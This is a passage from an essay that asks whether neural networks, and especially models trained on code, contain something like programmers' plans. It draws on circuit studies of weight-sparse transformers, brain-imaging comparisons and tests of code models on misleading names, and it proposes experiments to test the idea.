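The claim that neural networks contain something like programming plans could mean three things. Training may give a network reusable parts that work as schemas do. A network trained on code may represent the plans in the programs it processes, much as an experienced reader does. Or people who study networks may learn common motifs and then understand new circuits faster, as experts do with familiar code. Evidence for one of these ideas may not support another. The protein models' induction heads, for example, are reusable parts in networks that don't process code, and researchers might recognise them quickly even if they worked nothing like schemas.

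### A plan beside two network patterns

The table compares the counter variable plan with a feedforward loop and with the circuit that contains an induction head.

| Property | Counter variable plan | Feedforward loop | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Counts occurrences of an action | None | Continues a sequence that has appeared before |
| Slots | Counter, starting value, update, surrounding loop | Three nodes | Current token, its earlier occurrence, the token that followed |
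| Limits on what fills them | The counter is a whole number and its update is in a loop | Only the directions of the arrows | The earlier token must match the current one, at least roughly |
| Composition | Forms part of larger plans, such as the running total loop | Can share nodes and arrows with other loops | Combines attention heads from at least two layers |
| Expectation of a missing part | `count = 0` suggests a later `count = count + 1` | None | Predicts the next token from what followed last time |

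Whether a motif works like a schema also depends on when its slots are filled. Training fixes the weights of an induction circuit, but each prompt supplies new tokens, so one stored pattern handles many cases, as a schema does. In Claude's feedforward loop from Dallas to Austin, the three nodes are features for particular places, and no prompt can put other features there. Unioning over cases is similar. InceptionV1 has a circuit that joins left-facing and right-facing dog heads, but the network need not store the general idea of joining two cases. That idea may exist only in the researchers' description, which would make the motif a schema in a researcher's memory rather than in the network.

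A feedforward loop might be more like a control unit than a plan. Both kinds of pattern are few in number and abstract, and neither has a fixed purpose. The data flow of an ordinary program can have the same shape as a feedforward loop:

```
tax = gross * 0.2
net = gross - tax
```

Here `gross` affects `net` both directly and through `tax`. The same three arrows would appear in a program that adds `part` to `rest` to get `whole`, then divides `part` by `whole`. A reader who saw only the arrows could not tell that one program calculates pay and the other a proportion, just as knowing that a program contains a loop is not enough to tell what the loop is for.

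Feedforward loops are as abstract as control units, but a reader learns less from recognising one. A `while` loop always repeats its contents until its condition fails, but the effect of a feedforward loop depends on the signs and strengths of its connections. For example, a higher `gross` raises `net` by one route and lowers it by the other, whereas both routes from Dallas make "Austin" more likely. Control units also have keywords to mark their boundaries, and together they cover the whole program. Feedforward loops can overlap, and they leave out many connections.

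The induction circuit comes closer to a plan because it has a function, takes new contents from each prompt and predicts what is missing. But it has no default values, so after `count = 0` it can predict `count = count + 1` only if something similar has already appeared in the prompt. A programmer can predict that line from programs they read years ago. A language model may well predict it too, but the knowledge must then come from other parts of the model.

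Training records give another reason to doubt that networks form schemas. Li and Subramani tracked the small language model OLMo-2-1B through training and found that it reused the same components across prompts most consistently within the first 32 billion tokens, and less so later. If those components were becoming schemas, practice should have made their use more regular, as it seems to have done for Rist's students. But the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which are probably too large to be schemas, so the use of smaller parts within them could still have become more regular.

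A direct test would look for the errors that schemas cause. Researchers could take a circuit that seems to have slots, remove the information for one slot from the prompt, and check whether the circuit supplies a typical value. They could then give it a prompt that explicitly contradicts the typical value, as an unplan-like program does. The priming test compares reaction times, which a network doesn't have, but researchers could instead slightly increase the activity of one supposed part of the circuit and see whether the other parts respond more than equally close components outside it. This would measure more directly whether activating one part of a unit activates the rest.

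### Comparing code models with programmers' brains

A model that represents the counter plan should respond to counters regardless of their names or how far apart their lines are. It should also use one part of the plan to predict the others. Research on models of code has mostly measured simpler abilities than these.

In *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks*, Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues (2022) used brain scans of 24 people who had worked out the output of Python programs three to ten lines long. Activity in brain regions that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks let them predict, better than chance, whether a program contained a loop, a conditional or neither. It also let them predict, to some extent, how each of eight computer models represented the same program.

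Much of the match between the models and the brain data may come from the words and symbols in the programs, so it may not show that brains and models represent code alike. As a baseline, Srikant and colleagues gave every token a random list of numbers and added up the lists for each program. The sums reflect which tokens a program contains, but not their order or meaning. Only three of the eight models matched the brain data significantly better than this baseline, and one of the three was a simple count of tokens. The researchers suggest that the programs were so short that most of their other properties could be predicted from their tokens.

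They also did not test for plans. They mention a closer experiment by Ikutani and colleagues (2021), who used expert programmers' brain activity to tell whether code dealt with mathematics, searching, sorting or strings. Searching and sorting describe what a program does, not its control structure, but programs that do them may also differ in vocabulary, which could account for the result.

### Circuits in a model trained on Python

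In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

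Most of the tasks concern syntax, such as whether a line should end in a colon. The task closest to a programming plan is swapping two variables, where the model must complete `x, y = y,` with `x`. The researchers analyzed three other circuits by hand, and two of these show how a circuit can resemble part of a plan or achieve the same result as a plan by a different method.

One circuit tracks a variable's type. Early in the prompt, a variable called `current` is set to either an empty set or an empty string. When the name appears again, the model must predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. In Gao and colleagues' reconstruction, an attention head first copies the name `current` to the position of the set or string. A later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. These two steps have the same form as an induction circuit, although the paper doesn't make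 this comparison. Like a plan, the circuit connects lines that may be far apart. But it represents only the variable's type, which is one slot in the Yale group's frame for a counter.

The other circuit determines whether a list is inside another list, and so needs two closing brackets instead of one. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens. A later head responds only if the average is high enough. Suppose there are two opening brackets in 20 tokens, an average of 0.10. If the list grows to 100 tokens, the average falls to 0.02, which may be too low for the later head to respond. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

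A programmer tracking brackets would add one at each opening bracket and subtract one at each closing bracket, and the answer would not depend on the length of the list. So a network can do a task for which people have a plan without using anything like that plan. A circuit that counts is also easily confused with one that recognises counting. This circuit counts brackets in the text, but a model could track brackets by averaging and still represent the counters in the programs it reads.

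*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That should make circuits easier to read, but a single weight is much smaller than anything psychologists have called a plan.

### Confusing code and misleading names

Plans create expectations, so behaviour can serve as a rougher test. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) measured how unexpected each token was for a model using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. For human readers, they used recordings of eye movements and electrical brain activity from an earlier experiment with 24 programmers. Some of the Java snippets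 contained a pattern known to confuse people, such as `3 + V1++`, which uses the value of `V1` before increasing it.

The model's perplexity rose at the confusing patterns. Among the confusing snippets, it also correlated with the strength of a brain response in programmers that is associated with unexpected but plausible sentence endings (0.47, where 1 is perfect). In the clean versions, the correlation was close to zero. Some of the same code therefore seems to be hard for the model to predict and surprising to programmers. But these patterns are only a few symbols long, and they may simply be rarer than the clearer alternatives in both the model's training data and the code the programmers had read.

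Programs with misleading names are closer to the unplan-like programs, one of which stored a minimum in a variable called `max`. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with either neutral ones, such as `var0`, or names from an unrelated program (*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*). Large language models then chose between a description of what the code did and one of the unrelated program.

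| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost as well with neutral names as with the originals, so the rest of the code gave them enough information to choose correctly. Yet their accuracy fell by 20 to 25 percentage points when the names suggested the wrong answer. A reader who trusts the name `max` makes much the same mistake. Misleading names made little difference when the models only had to identify a variable's type and nearby code determined it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may resist misleading names better.

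Shen and colleagues did not test people, but *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of short functions. Misleading names lowered the accuracy of the two best models from 64 to 52 per cent and from 45 to 34 per cent. Accuracy also fell among students who reported little experience, from 34 to 26 per cent. It rose from 40 to 56 per cent among the most experienced students, and no model showed such a rise.

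Le and colleagues take the rise as a sign that experts rely on structure more than on names. The sample is too small to support much, since the percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones. The result would also be hard to reconcile with Soloway and Ehrlich's, in which advanced programmers lost their lead when the code was unconventional. The tasks may explain the difference. A reader predicting an output has to follow what the code does to a particular input, while one filling in a missing line can rely on expectation.

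The models trained to reason in steps tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. The other models showed almost no such relation. The model with the highest correlation answered only about one question in 20 correctly, so a shared pattern of difficulty doesn't imply shared understanding. Some programs may just be harder for anyone to follow.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed the meaning of the symbols instead of the names. They gave 11 models the formal rules of a small programming language, then altered the rules so that, for example, a plus sign meant subtraction. The best accuracy at predicting a program's final state was about 90 per cent under the ordinary rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules were altered or the programs became more complex.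 In Minsky's account, a default should be replaced once better information arrives, but the models often kept the default even though the prompt contained the correct rule. This is a schema-like error, but it involves the usual meaning of a symbol rather than a programming plan.

### Testing a model for plans

In all these experiments, a familiar name or symbol could have misled the model even if it used no plan. The averaging programs of 1983 would be a better starting point because their names are accurate and only the plan is unusual. The originals may be in the models' training data, so researchers could write many new pairs of this kind and compare the probabilities a model gives to `count = 0` and `count = -1`. A strong preference for 0 in the unplan-like programs would match what the advanced programmers did.

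Even that result would have a simpler explanation, since `count = 0` is extremely common text. Neutral variable names would help rule this out. A stronger test would look for features that are active whenever a program counts something, across several languages and layouts. Inhibiting those features should then make the model less likely to predict the line that updates the counter, but no less likely to predict other lines of similar form.

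The priming test needs more adaptation. While a model processes line 7 (`total = total + order`) of the order-averaging program, researchers could block information from line 2, which belongs to the same plan, or from line 6, which is in the same loop. If the model organises code by plan, losing line 2 should impair its processing more than losing line 6. But lines 2 and 7 also share the name `total`, so the model could connect them by matching that name alone. The comparison would therefore have to include lines that use `total` for an unrelated purpose, such as printing it for debugging.

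### Whether motifs help researchers read circuits

The third claim is about people, and Olah and colleagues stated it as an expectation without testing it. Of the three, it is the closest to what psychologists studied in programmers. It could be true even if networks contain no schemas, just as a doctor can have a schema of typical symptoms without the patient's body containing one.

Gao and colleagues report that each circuit they worked out by hand took a researcher about a day. They chose circuits that looked simple, and the day included removing unnecessary parts and checking their interpretation by experiment. They studied three circuits and didn't compare researchers, so the figure can't show whether knowing a motif saves time.

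Knowing motifs could also mislead researchers. Détienne's experts missed errors in lines they were sure they could predict. Similarly, a researcher who recognises an induction head may stop looking before checking the neighbouring MLP block, which the copying also depends on.

The programming experiments would be fairly easy to adapt here, because Gao and colleagues have released their circuits and software for displaying them. Experienced and inexperienced researchers could try to fill in the missing connection in circuit diagrams. Half of the circuits would use familiar motifs, and the rest would do the same job in an unusual way, such as by spreading one feature over several neurons. Experience should help more with the familiar circuits. Since experienced researchers also know more about networks in general, a better design would teach one motif to half of a group of beginners and a different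 motif to the rest, then time everyone on new circuits that use either motif.

In a priming test, researchers would study a circuit diagram and then say whether particular nodes had been in it. If they remember circuits by motif, they should recognise a node faster after another node from the same motif than after one from the same layer. Layers would replace control units in this test because they are obvious from the diagram whatever the circuit does.

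### Networks have no authors

The main objection to the comparison is that people write programs for other people to read. Soloway and Ehrlich's rules of discourse, including the one against unused code, depend on this, and so does the usefulness of names. Shen and colleagues point out that renaming a variable throughout a program changes what a reader expects but not how the program behaves.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors and doesn't penalize arrangements that would baffle a researcher. An unused connection may be left over from an earlier stage of training, so a researcher can't infer a reason for it the way a reader of code might. A network's features may not match human concepts either. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence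 is against individual units storing them. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond when one side of an area has fine detail and the other side doesn't. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background, but the researchers had not thought of such a feature beforehand.

The objection is much weaker against the idea that models of code represent plans. Those models are trained on programs that people wrote for one another, so the training data contains the conventions. A model that predicts code well is likely to have learned them, even if it uses strange circuits to do so.

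For the circuits themselves, the best reply is that training may favour common solutions even though no author is trying to be understood. If so, knowing one network's circuits could help a researcher understand another's. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether separately trained networks learn the same features, and proposed three ways to match neurons across networks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a stronger recent proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

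Similar representations don't establish that two networks share circuits. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be active on nearly the same images and still be different features. Two networks might also represent the same things but use them in different calculations. The bracket circuit is stronger evidence of shared circuits, because a weakness that Gao and colleagues deduced from the wiring of a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. They think it plausible that sparse and dense models of all sizes share some motifs. To test this, researchers could train several networks from different random starting weights, first on the same code and then on different code, and check whether each tracks a variable's type in the same two steps.

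If the reply is right, networks may have a counterpart to plans, in solutions that keep recurring because they work, but they would have no counterpart to rules of discourse unless somebody imposed one. Forcing most weights to zero is an attempt to impose one, much like a style rule that limits how many other lines each line may refer to. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The constraint also limits only the number of connections, so a neuron with very few of them can still respond to several unrelated things.
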